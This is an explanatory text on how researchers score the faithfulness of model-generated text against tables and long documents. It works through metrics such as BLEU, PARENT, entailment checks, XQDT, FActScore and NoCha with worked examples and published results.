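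Van Deemter acknowledges that the scheme has gaps. It doesn't account for how much a text adds or omits. "The cat is on the mat" is independent of the input, so it gets the same label as the sentence about the widow. A checker who reads "wall-to-wall sunshine" literally might also object that the weather data don't mention walls. And the scheme can't settle the market example until someone decides what background knowledge may be used to judge what "follows from" the input.

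Eduardo Calò, Saad Mahamood, Albert Gatt and van Deemter tested a logic-based scheme with both human annotators and language models. They were the first to apply such a framework to real data-to-text material. Calò (2026) reports in *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language* that the annotators reached only low to modest accuracy, depending on the type of data. Language models showed more promise, and using them would make the scheme practical on a large scale.

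The poor human results suggest that exact definitions can be hard to apply. Annotators have to compare the text with the data in both directions, and one missed detail can put a text in a different category. These results measure accuracy, while those in *CogniBench* measure agreement. Annotators can agree with one another and all be wrong, so the two results don't show that legal criteria work better than logical ones.

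### Setting a rule and testing its effect

A tester can handle all this with a fairly short procedure.

**Researchers should write the rule before scoring.** For Harrowmere, it could read "Treat anything missing from the record as unknown. You may assume what most adults know about old towns in general, but nothing about a particular person." Under this rule, annotators would accept the market and reject "widow". The rule should also list any properties for which the source is complete, and give the genre if the world is invented. Two annotators can try it on a few dozen sentences and add the ones they dispute as worked examples. Researchers should publish the final version with the results. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025), a survey of human evaluations of hallucination, found that researchers often left out their guidelines and agreement figures.

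Evaluations should report contradictions and unsupported additions separately, because a combined total can hide how a model does on each. Song and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on texts written by a larger one. The small model averaged 0.05 uncheckable statements per text, about the same as the better of two 32-billion-parameter models and fewer than the other. But it also averaged 1.13 incorrect facts, more than twice as many as any of the three large models they tested. It might therefore suit someone who mainly wants to avoid invented details, but not someone who needs correct numbers.

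A tester can vary the scoring rule and see whether the ranking changes. This takes little extra work if annotators use four labels from the start: supported by the source alone, supported with background knowledge, unsupported, and contradicted. The tester can then count the second label as a pass or a failure without having anyone reread the texts. If the source might be complete, the tester can also recount the unsupported claims as contradictions.

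Filippova's results include a case where the ranking does change. Her raters judged 200 examples from each system, with three ratings per example:

| System | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Table cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filippova's, using word overlap | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| Earlier system by Tian and colleagues | 68% | 92% | 4.1 |
| Filippova's, using a language model | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |
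| Standard system | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |

The word-overlap system leads by eight points if only "faithful" counts and trails by ten if "mostly faithful" counts too. It had learned to avoid words that don't appear in the table, which probably kept it from making inferences such as "French" from "Paris". The standard system comes last of the four under either rule. A tester should publish both rankings of the top two, along with the coverage figures, since the system by Tian and colleagues conveyed the least information.

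## Scoring a text against a table

For many years, researchers scored text generated from a table by comparing it with a *reference text* that a person had written on the same subject. They usually used BLEU, a machine translation metric that counts how many short word sequences in the generated text also appear in the reference. This comparison is fair only if the table supports everything in the reference, but many references contain claims that it doesn't support.

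The best-studied case is WikiBio, the dataset used in Filippova's experiment, which pairs about 728,000 tables from Wikipedia biographies with the articles' opening sentences. The writers weren't describing the tables, so they included whatever seemed worth knowing. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) had three crowdworkers compare each reference in a sample with its table. By majority vote, 62% of the references contained information a reader could not infer from the table. The workers often disagreed about what a reader could infer, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the problem affects much of the data.

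One of their examples is the drummer Michael Dahlquist. His table gives Seattle as his birthplace and doesn't mention a band, but the reference calls him "a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm". They made up three outputs that all gave his name and dates correctly and differed only in the ending:

| Ending | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|
| a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | 0.79 | 0.76 |
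| a drummer | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| a drummer from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.84 |

BLEU gives its highest score to the false ending, because "in the" and "band" also appear in the reference. PARENT, the paper's own metric, ranks the three endings correctly.

The same thing happens with real systems. The table below adds BLEU scores to the human ratings of the four systems described earlier. It also includes a fifth system, from 2018, that had the best published BLEU score on this data.

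| System | BLEU | Rated faithful |
|---|---|---|
| System from 2018 | 45.4 | 41% |
| Standard system | 41.0 | 51% |
| Tian and colleagues' | 38.1 | 68% |
| Filippova's, using word overlap | 36.5 | 76% |
| Filippova's, using a language model | 36.1 | 66% |

Apart from the last row, the order by BLEU is exactly the reverse of the order by faithfulness.

Models also learn from such references. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Faithfulness in Open Domain Table-to-text Generation from an Entity-centric View*, studied WikiPerson, a similar collection with longer texts. They counted the names and dates in each reference that matched nothing in the table, which by their figures averaged about eight per text. They then trained one model on the 5% of examples with the lowest rate of unmatched names and another on a random 5%. The first model wrote 1.8 unmatched names per 100 tokens and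 the second 9.4, while both covered over 98% of the table. But the first model's BLEU score was 11.8 and the second's was 26.8. Part of that gap arose because the first model wrote shorter texts, but choosing by BLEU would still have meant picking the model that made more things up.

### Counting claims by hand

It is better to compare the text with the table itself. The Harrowmere sentence makes six claims:

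| Claim | Record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harrowmere trades in salt | main trade: salt | supported |
| It has 4,300 people | population: 4,300 | supported |
| It is on the River Ade | stands on: River Ade | supported |
| It dates from 821 | founded: 812 | contradiction |
| Its ruler is Ysolt Venn | ruler: Ysolt Venn | supported |
| Ysolt Venn is a widow | nothing | unsupported addition |

*Precision* is the share of the text's claims that the table supports, and *recall* is the share of the table's facts that the text conveys correctly. F1, as used here, combines the two:

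- Precision = 4/6 = 0.67
- Recall = 4/8 = 0.50
- F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50) = 0.57

This F1 counts claims and facts, unlike the word-overlap F1 in earlier sections. Small edits to the sentence change the scores in different ways:

| Text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 821 corrected to 812 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 821 and "widow" deleted | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
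| "Harrowmere stands on the River Ade." | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Correcting the date raises both scores, because a contradiction counts as both a false claim and a missing fact. Deleting the two bad claims makes precision perfect but doesn't change recall. As in KNUDGE, a text can get perfect precision by saying very little. The last sentence conveys only one of the eight facts, with a precision of 1.00. When the task was to choose what to include, the tester should calculate recall only over the facts that the text was supposed to contain.

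The count also depends on how the tester splits the sentence. If "Harrowmere is a town" counts as a separate claim, precision rises to 5/7, or 0.71, even though the text is the same. A wrong founding date also counts the same as an invented widowhood, which is another reason to report contradictions and additions separately.

Most automatic metrics for tables approximate this count. The older ones rely on models that are now badly out of date, so their results are mainly of historical interest, but the mistakes they typically make are still useful to know.

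### PARENT: word sequences and the table

PARENT, the metric by Dhingra and colleagues, still uses a reference but checks it against the table. It works in four steps.

1. **Support.** For every sequence *g* of one to four words, it estimates the probability *w*(*g*) that the table supports the sequence. In the simplest version, this is the share of the words in *g* that occur somewhere in the table. For "founded in 812", *w* is 2/3, because the table contains "founded" and "812" but not "in". For "founded in 821", it is 1/3.
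2. **Precision.** A sequence in the generated text gets full credit if the reference contains it and partial credit *w*(*g*) if not. For sequences of *n* words,

   *E*<sub>n</sub> = Σ<sub>g</sub> #(*g*) [*p*(*g*) + (1 − *p*(*g*)) *w*(*g*)] / Σ<sub>g</sub> #(*g*)

Here #(*g*) is how often the sequence occurs in the generated text, and *p*(*g*) is the share of those occurrences that the reference matches. The metric takes the geometric mean over the four lengths.
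3. **Recall.** The first part of recall measures how much of the reference the text reproduces, giving little weight to sequences that the table doesn't support. The second measures how much of each table value appears in the text. A weight λ sets the balance: recall = (recall of reference)<sup>1−λ</sup> × (recall of table)<sup>λ</sup>.
4. **Score.** The metric combines precision and recall into an F-score and averages this over all texts.

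For the Harrowmere sentence, the table part of recall is 4/8, which matches the count by hand partly by luck. The value for town walls is "none", so a model that correctly wrote "Harrowmere has no town walls" would get no credit for it.

Dhingra and colleagues compared PARENT with 8,800 human choices between pairs of texts. Across four very different systems, PARENT scores had a correlation of 0.91 with human preferences, against 0.55 for BLEU. Across 13 versions of the same system, the figures were 0.76 and 0.41. ROUGE, another metric based on references, had a correlation of −0.59 across those versions, so a developer who used it to adjust the system would probably have made it worse. On single pairs of texts, however, PARENT agreed with the human choice only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the disagreement is noise, since only one worker judged each pair.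 Even so, PARENT is too weak on single texts to be trusted to find their errors, though it can help to rank systems.

The simple version's biggest weakness is that it doesn't check relations between names. Suppose a model writes that Harrowmere has "ruler Orrin" and "patron god Ysolt Venn". Every word in these phrases occurs in the table, so *w* is 1 for both, although both are false. The simple version also misses paraphrases, so "ruled" gets no support from a table that contains only "ruler".

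Filippova points out that PARENT can also give credit for unsupported facts that match the reference. In her experiment, the 2018 system had the highest PARENT F-score, though raters found it the least faithful of the five systems. It had the lowest precision but the highest recall, and the F-score combines the two. A tester who cares about faithfulness should look at precision alone.

### Extracting facts from the text

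Another approach is to turn the text back into a table and compare the two tables. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, did this for reports on basketball games. Each game came with 628 records, such as the number of points a player scored. Their extraction model found the names and numbers in each sentence and predicted how they were related, so from "Miami Heat" and "95" it could produce the record "Miami Heat, points, 95". They then computed three scores:

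- *Relation generation* is the share of extracted records that match the table, reported with the number of matching records.
- *Content selection* is the precision and recall of the extracted records against those in a human-written report.
- *Content ordering* compares the order of the records in the two reports.

Only the first metric measures whether the text is faithful to the table. The other two compare the text with a reference to measure whether the model chose and ordered its facts as a sportswriter would.

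A simple program that filled in templates scored 99% on relation generation, and the best neural system scored 71%. The less accurate neural system again got the higher BLEU score, 14.5 compared with 6.9 for the template program.

The extractor was over 90% accurate on the relations it predicted, but it found only about 60% of those it could have found, so errors in the other 40% go unnoticed. Wiseman and colleagues also had people count supported and contradicted facts in single sentences. By those counts, 42% to 68% of the facts in the four neural systems' sentences were supported, close to the extractor's 48% to 69%. For human-written reports, the extractor's figure was 92% and the raters' only 74%. It isn't clear which was more accurate, since comparing prose with hundreds of statistics is hard for people too.

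An extractor also finds only the kinds of fact it was trained to extract. In one generated report, the Houston Rockets won "in front of their home crowd". Nothing in the table supported that phrase, and it contains no number to extract. An extractor built for records like Harrowmere's would probably have no category for marriage, so it would miss "widow" and give a precision of 4/5 instead of 4/6. It should still detect that the table has no record "Harrowmere, ruler, Orrin".

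*Slot error rate* is an older and simpler relative, mostly used for short descriptions with a fixed set of properties, or "slots". A script searches the text for phrases that express each value, and then

slot error rate = (missing + wrong + added slots) / slots in the table

Harrowmere has three missing slots and one wrong one, which gives 4/8, or 0.50. "Widow" again doesn't count unless someone has written a pattern for it. Dušek and Kasner examined a script of this kind for restaurant descriptions. It marked a family-friendly restaurant's description as incomplete because it didn't match "for all the family", and it didn't flag invented details such as "with full service". The script was right about 99.5% of the time on 400 outputs from one family of systems, and 88.5% on 200 descriptions by people, who phrase things in more ways.

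Matching names is cruder still, but it needs no patterns or extra training. Liu, Zheng and colleagues used a standard tool to find names and dates in a text and treated any that didn't match a table value as invented. Human annotators agreed with 93.7% of those decisions, but the researchers warned that the method could miss errors that involve no name. Their best system cut unmatched names by 94%, from 9.9 to 0.6 per 100 tokens, but the share of words that people marked as invented fell by only 61%, from 20.9% to 8.1%. The system was trained to avoid unmatched names, so the metric overstated its improvement. Name matching also can't catch a text that wrongly names Orrin as ruler, because Orrin is in the table.

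### Entailment in both directions

An *entailment model* decides whether one passage supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open. Dušek and Kasner applied one to tables without training it on any table data. They turned each fact into a short sentence with a template and then made two kinds of check:

1. To find omissions, they asked whether the generated text supports each fact, one at a time.
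2. To find additions, they asked whether all the facts together support the whole text.

For Harrowmere, the first check should fail four times, on the founding date, the start of the reign, the walls and the god, so the wrong date looks like an omission. The second check should also fail, but it gives one answer for the whole text. The tester can't tell whether 821 or "widow" caused the failure, and correcting only the date wouldn't change the result. Splitting the text into claims first would solve this, as most methods for long documents now do.

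The model's three-way answer is not fully reliable, because it can label an omission as a contradiction. In the Blue Spice example, the generated text never mentioned that the place was a pub, yet the entailment model gave "contradiction" a probability of 0.87. Dušek and Kasner sensibly treated "contradiction" and "left open" the same and checked only whether the model found support.

On 13,230 restaurant descriptions, the entailment method gave the same one of four labels as the handwritten script 91% of the time. Inspection of 100 disagreements found the entailment method right in 45 and the script right in 34. The other 21 were unclear, or both were wrong. On WebNLG, a more varied collection of fact triples and texts, the method agreed with human ratings over 75% of the time, and the human rating was wrong in 42 of 100 disagreements. Raters had marked down some accurate texts for clumsy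 writing.

Templates cause many of the method's errors. For the triple "Aenir, language, English", the template produced "One of the languages of Aenir is English language". Aenir is a book, and the model rejected the statement that it "is written in English". A tester with an invented world can reduce this problem by writing one careful template for each property. The method should then at least catch swapped relations, because "the ruler of Harrowmere is Ysolt Venn" doesn't follow from a text in which Orrin is the ruler.

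### Asking questions of the text and the table

*Data-QuestEval* (Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues, 2021) replaced the entailment model with questions. One model writes questions from the table, and another tries to answer them from the text. Unanswerable questions suggest omissions. The models then write questions from the text and try to answer them from the table, which should expose additions. For example, if a text wrongly reports that an astronomer died in California, the question of where he died has no answer in the table and scores zero.

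Few datasets of questions about tables existed, so they made their own. They used a model that could write questions about ordinary passages to generate questions and answers from the reference texts, then paired these with the matching tables. Models trained on this data could ask and answer questions about tables directly. But the references contain facts that the tables lack, so some of the WikiBio training questions must have had answers that weren't in the table. Training on such questions is a poor way to teach a model to notice missing information.

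The method compares answers by similarity of meaning, so "French" can match "France". This leniency is useful for words but risky for numbers, since 821 might get partial credit for resembling 812.

On WebNLG, the scores had a correlation of 0.74 with human ratings of meaning, compared with 0.64 for PARENT and 0.51 for BLEU. On WikiBio the correlation was only 0.18, which was the highest of the metrics Rebuffel and colleagues tried but still too weak to be much use in judging a text. When they trained the question models on restaurant data instead, the WebNLG correlation barely changed, but the WikiBio correlation fell to 0.16 and was no longer statistically significant.

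The method can also catch only errors that its questions cover. "Who rules Harrowmere?" would catch the error of naming Orrin as ruler. But if that is the only question about the end of the original sentence, the answer is "Ysolt Venn" and the method misses "widow".

### XQDT: a list of mismatches

A method from August 2026 comes closest to the count by hand. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, trained language models to read a set of fact triples and a text and write out a list with four labels. "Correct", "incorrect" and "omitted" apply to facts in the table, and "extra" applies to facts that only the text contains. The scores follow from the list:

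- Precision = correct / (correct + incorrect + extra)
- Recall = correct / (correct + incorrect + omitted)

Harrowmere has four correct facts, one incorrect, three omitted and one extra, so the formulas give 4/6 and 4/8 again. Unlike the older scores, these come with a list that a person can check line by line.

A fact is labelled "incorrect" if one of its three parts is wrong or if its subject and value are swapped. If two or more parts are otherwise wrong, it is labelled "omitted". For example, if a text has "Berlin is the capital of Germany" in place of "Paris is the capital of France", the fact about Paris counts as omitted. The omission count can therefore include what a reader would call plain errors.

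To get training examples, Efimov-Zhang and colleagues started with tables and texts that matched and altered the tables:

- They added related facts to the table, which the text then omitted.
- They removed facts from the table, which left the text with extra ones. They also joined two texts and kept only one of the tables.
- They replaced one part of a fact, or swapped its subject and value, to make it incorrect. They did not swap relations such as "sibling", which mean the same in both directions.

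They checked 180 of these examples by hand. The intended error was valid in 94%, and 86% had no other errors that the labels missed.

The swaps give the model examples of the wrong relations that word matching misses. A text that makes Anna the mother of Berta, when the table lists Berta as the mother of Anna, contains a type of error the model has seen in training. But some swaps are too easy to detect. One turned "Wildwood, price range, high" into "high, price range, Wildwood", which a model could reject without reading the text.

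On new examples altered in the same way, a version with 14 billion parameters scored an F1 of about 97 out of 100 for both omitted and incorrect facts and 81 for extra ones. Extra facts are harder because the model has to find them in the prose and put them into triples, instead of copying them from the table. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, was given only instructions and scored 82 for omitted facts, 78 for incorrect ones and 18 for extra ones. The 18 probably understates its ability, because an answer counted only if all three parts of the triple exactly matched the expected one, and the trained models had learned the dataset's property names.

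Human ratings are a better test, and the results on them vary more. The table shows rank correlations with two sets of human ratings for texts from WebNLG. A value of 1 would mean that the metric ranked the texts in the same order as people did.

| Method | First set, precision | First set, recall | Second set, precision | Second set, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-QuestEval | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
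| Entailment in both directions | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.1 with instructions | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| XQDT, 8 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| XQDT, 14 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The 8-billion version is clearly best on the first set of ratings, but on the second it is about level with an entailment method from 2020. The larger version did slightly better on the altered tables and much worse on the first set of ratings. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues suggest that the larger version learned patterns specific to their artificial errors. They tried about a dozen models, and picking the best one after seeing the results somewhat inflates the figure of 0.89.

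XQDT is still weak at detecting added facts. On restaurant descriptions with crowdsourced labels, its 8-billion-parameter version found 83% of the texts with missing facts but only 23% of those with added ones. The entailment method found 90% and 33%. The labelers hardly agreed with one another about additions, so no metric could have scored well against their labels. Even so, a clean XQDT report doesn't prove that a text has no invented details.

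In the sentence "Harrowmere has no town walls because its god Orrin forbids them," both recorded facts are right, but the link between them is invented. A method built on triples has to detect that link and report it as an extra fact, which is what XQDT does least well.

A model can also use the list to revise texts. When Efimov-Zhang and colleagues gave the list to Llama 3.1 8B as instructions for revising texts by an already strong system, the PARENT score barely changed, from 65.6 to 65.7. When the same model revised the texts using its own criticism, the score fell to 62.7. Texts revised with XQDT will tend to contain the errors that XQDT misses, so their final score should come from a different method.

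### Running statements as code

Some statements, such as "Most patients older than 60 have cholesterol above 200," depend on several rows of a table rather than on any single fact. A list of triples is little help in checking them. In a September 2026 study, Eida and colleagues turned such statements into small programs.

GPT-5.5 invented 100 tables on subjects such as health care and farming, each with 5 to 10 columns. The four tested models wrote 20 statements about each table. Each model then wrote a Python function for each of its statements, and a computer ran the functions on the table. While writing the functions, the models saw the column names but not the values, so they couldn't write code that merely repeated an answer they had worked out by reading the table.

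The code follows the logical meaning of the statement. If *A* is the set of rows the statement is about and *B* is the set of rows with the property in question, "most *A* are *B*" is true when

|*A* ∩ *B*| > ½ |*A*|

In one table, six patients are over 60 and three of them have cholesterol above 200. The statement that more than half of the patients over 60 have cholesterol above 200 is therefore false, but a human reader could easily miss the error.

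People then checked the statements about 30 tables for each model, 2,400 in all:

| Model | True according to the code | True according to people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 56.3% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.3% | 75.3% | 91.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 89.0% | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.3% | 96.5% | 97.5% |

The code agreed with people on 91.2% of statements, rejecting 172 true ones and passing 39 false ones. Eida and colleagues conclude that the code's scores are cautious lower limits. That is right for the totals here, but partly because about 1,920 of the statements were true and only 480 were false. The code got roughly 9% of the true statements and 8% of the false ones wrong, so with mostly false statements the total could be too high.

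The mistakes were often basic, especially in code by the smallest model. One function rejected "Most employees have a performance rating of 4.0 or higher" because a single employee had 3.8, as if "most" meant "all". Another was supposed to confirm that at least one corn farm used less than 645 kg of fertilizer, but it reported a farm that used 611 kg as a violation. In at least eight cases, the function reported no violations but still returned "false".

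Because each model wrote the code that checked its own statements, a weak model lost points for both false statements and bad code. The gap between the best and worst models was 48 points when scored by the code and 40 when judged by humans. A tester comparing models should have one strong model write all the code, and try it first on statements already known to be true or false. This would also help when a model confuses two columns, such as the two blood pressure readings, because a model that writes its own code may repeat the mistake there and confirm a false statement.

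Running the code also does little to detect omissions. Eida and colleagues found that each model's statements involved at least 93% of the rows, but a single statement that begins "All patients" can involve every row. And code can test only what the columns record. It could easily compare 821 with 812, but no column in Harrowmere's table would let it check whether Ysolt Venn is a widow.

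## Scoring a text against a long document

With a table, a checker can read every row for each claim. With a novel or a long report, it first has to find the part that matters. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the generated text into claims.
2. Search the document for passages relevant to each claim.
3. Decide whether those passages support the claim.
4. Combine the verdicts into a score.

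Suppose Harrowmere had a 300-page chronicle instead of an eight-row record, and a model's summary included this:

> Ysolt Venn came to power in 1041. She doubled the salt trade and never left the town.

A single sentence in the chronicle could confirm the date. Checking the claim about the salt trade requires finding two figures, which may be chapters apart. Checking that she never left requires reading the whole chronicle, because a journey mentioned on any page would make the claim false.

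### Splitting the text into claims

Many checkers follow the method of *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which scored model-written biographies against Wikipedia. It split each biography into short statements that each contained one piece of information. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 of these statements on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported statements. A single verdict on a mixed sentence would not have shown which statements were supported.

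For a text *y* with a set of claims *A*<sub>y</sub>, and a source *C*, the score is

*f*(*y*) = (1 / |*A*<sub>y</sub>|) Σ<sub>a</sub> 1[*C* supports *a*]

The last term is 1 if the source supports claim *a* and 0 if it doesn't, so the formula gives the claim precision described in the previous section. A model's overall score is the average over its texts, leaving out refusals. Human checkers gave InstructGPT 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies, which did not lower its score. Min and colleagues therefore recommend also publishing the refusal rate and the average number of claims.

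The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict or repeat itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions. They are reasonable for checking a biography against an encyclopaedia, but less so for a novel. Readers can argue about a character's motives, a murder matters more than the colour of a coat, and the text can contradict itself because narrators sometimes lie.

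Splitting can also separate a pronoun from its name. "She doubled the salt trade" is useless as a search query by itself because it doesn't identify "she". For *FABLES*, a study of book summaries, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 to make every claim understandable alone and to include its time, place and cause where possible. They checked 100 of the resulting claims and traced all of them to the summaries, with nothing added.

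However, the added context makes claims longer, and a longer claim has more parts that can be wrong. One such claim was that Patricia Liu, Athena's mother, discovers that June has sold Athena's manuscript and confronts her. In the novel, Patricia never confronts June. Readers rated between 7% and 17% of each model's claims as only partly supported, so splitting did not fully solve the problem of half-right sentences.

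One invented detail can also produce several failed claims. If a model invents a husband for Ysolt Venn and then describes his trade and his death, all three claims fail. Min and colleagues labelled many such follow-on claims "irrelevant" but still counted them as failures in their scores.

### Searching for evidence

Min and colleagues also automated all four steps. InstructGPT split each biography into claims, a program retrieved Wikipedia passages for each claim, and a language model labelled the claim true or false. The best version based on Llama differed from the human score by 1.4 points for InstructGPT, 0.4 for ChatGPT and 9.9 for PerplexityAI. A version based on ChatGPT differed by 5.1, 6.8 and 0.8 points. The error rate of under 2% in the paper's summary therefore depends on picking the right version for each model, which a tester can't do without human scores.

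A total can also be close when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. The ChatGPT version judged single claims better than the Llama version, but most of its mistakes were accepting claims that Wikipedia didn't support. The Llama version made mistakes in both directions, and they largely cancelled out in the total.

Checking some claims takes more than a few passages. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found seven that a checker could reject only after reading a whole page. One was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. No sentence contradicted this, but neither her page nor the film's mentioned the other. Rejecting a claim because it is never mentioned is the closed-world reasoning described earlier, and it works only if the checker has seen everything that might have mentioned the fact.

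Stories add another difficulty, because facts change. If Harrowmere builds walls halfway through its chronicle, "Harrowmere has no walls" is true of the early chapters and false of the late ones. A search may return passages from both early and late chapters, and the verdict then depends on which one it ranks first. Including the time in the claim helps, as in "Harrowmere had no walls when Ysolt Venn came to power". The checker also needs the date of the events in each passage, which the passage may not include.

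### Readers who know the whole book

Paying people to read novels just to check summaries is expensive, so Kim and colleagues hired 14 people who had already read novels published in 2023 or 2024. Choosing recent books also reduced the risk that the models had trained on them. For each book, a reader judged five model-written summaries, which took about 11 hours. In total, the readers judged 3,158 claims from 130 summaries of 26 books, at a cost of $5,200.

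The share of faithful claims ranged from 69% for Mixtral to 91% for Claude 3 Opus. Kim and colleagues examined 205 unfaithful claims. Half needed indirect reasoning to refute, and only 37% contradicted a direct statement in the book. Readers also complained that the summaries left out important events and gave too much space to the end of the book. Checking the claims alone can't detect either problem.

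The researchers next tried to replace the readers with a model, using seven of the books. Of the 723 claims in this test, 69 were unfaithful, so a checker that approved everything would have been right 90% of the time. They therefore calculated F1 for the unfaithful claims alone. This score is high only if a checker finds most of those claims and raises few false alarms. The best checker, Claude 3 Opus with the whole book in its prompt, scored 58.2 out of 100. The test was easier than real use because it left out the claims that readers had called partly supported or impossible to verify.

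They also tried giving the checker only the quotations that readers had picked as evidence. The checker did worse with these than with five passages found by an automatic search. The readers' quotations were relevant but often short, and they probably made sense to someone who remembered the rest of the book. One reader wrote that for some general claims she could have used 20 or 30 quotations.

### Why a few passages can't settle a claim about a book

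*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) tested this more directly. Readers of 67 novels, nearly all of them new, wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, each pairing a true claim with a false one about the same event or character. In the test, called NoCha, a model sees one claim at a time and gets credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly. Random guessing would score 25%.

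GPT-4o did best, getting 55.8% of pairs right. Getting a pair right is harder than getting one claim right, and on single claims GPT-4o was right about 77% of the time. Other readers of six of the books checked 152 single claims and gave the expected answer 97.4% of the time.

For 121 of the pairs, readers recorded how much of the book someone would need in order to decide. The table gives the percentage of pairs that models labelled correctly. The third column averages the results of six commercial models that had the full book. The last two columns give results for GPT-4o when it had only the 5 or 50 passages that best matched the words of the claim.

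| Evidence needed | Share of pairs | Full book, six models | 5 passages, GPT-4o | 50 passages, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12% | 59.8 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| One longer passage | 40% | 47.6 | 22.9 | 45.8 |
| The whole book | 48% | 41.6 | 25.9 | 41.4 |

With five passages, GPT-4o did no better than guessing, except on pairs that could be judged from a sentence or two. It did considerably better with 50 passages, which made up 17% of a book on average. The table doesn't show that 50 passages are as good as the full book, because the top row covers only 15 pairs and the full-book column includes models weaker than GPT-4o. On about 350 pairs that allow a direct comparison, GPT-4o got 58.2% right with the book and 51.0% with 50 passages.

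One false claim stated that none of the writers on a train went on an excursion to a gorge, because they had to stay for a festival event. Claude 3 Opus labeled it true based on a passage in which chairs stood ready for the festival while the other tourists left. But another character, Juliet, is also a writer, and she went. A better-matching passage about the festival would not have helped, because checking the claim required knowing who all the writers were and where each had gone.

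The same applies to "Ysolt Venn never left the town". A search for "left the town" could miss a chapter that opens with her at a wedding in another city. Finding no journey in five passages is weak evidence that she stayed, so the checker would have to read every chapter in which she appears.

Missing evidence also makes true claims look false. When given five passages, GPT-4o labelled 90% of the false claims correctly but only 34% of the true ones, because it called most claims false. Such a checker would wrongly flag many claims in a faithful summary as unsupported.

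On four collections of short stories, Claude 3 Opus was up to 44.5 points less accurate when given the whole collection than when given only the relevant story. The six models also did worse on invented worlds, averaging 38.8% on fantasy and other speculative fiction, compared with 46.8% on contemporary fiction and 56.4% on historical fiction. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can rely on what they already know when a story is set in the real world. But the speculative books were also longer, and their readers may have written harder claims.

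These models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current ones perform. The breakdown by evidence stays useful longer because it depends on the books as well as the models. Even when models chose the correct label, between 17% and 66% of their explanations contained errors, and GPT-4o once supported a correct label with a sentence that wasn't in the book. A tester can catch invented quotations automatically by requiring exact quotations and searching the document for them.

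### ConStory-Bench: checking a story against itself

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built their checker around such quotations. Their benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Of these, 751 give only a basic premise, 432 an opening to continue, 422 an outline to expand and 395 a fixed beginning and ending.

An LLM judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, then looks for places where the story contradicts itself. It goes through the story once for each of five categories and picks out passages that might conflict. It compares these in pairs, and for each contradiction it records both passages word for word, their positions and an explanation. The five categories contain 19 types of error:

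| Category | Types | An error the checker reported |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | 6 | A label dates a donation to 1983, but the donor made it in the late 1970s. |
| Characterization | 4 | A hitchhiker set out "a full decade before the millennium turned" and later says he has travelled for about six years. |
| World-building | 3 | An opera house is a ruin and later full of life. |
| Factual detail | 3 | Dorian's eyes are blue and later emerald. |
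| Narrative and style | 3 | The narration switches between third and first person within a paragraph. |

Readers can check the judge against the quotations, and two of these examples look doubtful. The hitchhiker set out around 1990, so six years of travel is correct if the scene takes place in 1996. The passage about the lively opera house begins "It happened on a night when", which sounds like a memory from before the building fell into ruin. In both cases, the judge seems to have overlooked when the events happened.

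Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, instructed one of their judges to look for facts that conflict at the same point in the story's time, and to ignore quoted lies, disputed testimony, dreams and figures of speech. The same rule would help here. Li and colleagues concede that their checker can't distinguish a deliberate surprise from a mistake.

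### Errors per 10,000 words

A long story has more room for errors than a short one, so Li and colleagues divide by length:

error density = errors / (words / 10,000)

Their worked example has five stories:

| Story | Words | Errors | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 2 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 800 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the last column is 1.43, but dividing all six errors by all 32,800 words gives a pooled rate of 1.83 per 10,000 words. The two differ because averaging gives the 800-word story as much weight as the 10,000-word one. Li and colleagues define a model's score as the average over stories but use the pooled rate in this example, so a tester should state which one a result uses.

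Here are the results for some of the systems they tested:

| System | Average words | Errors per story | Error density |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 | 0.53 | 0.669 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.447 |

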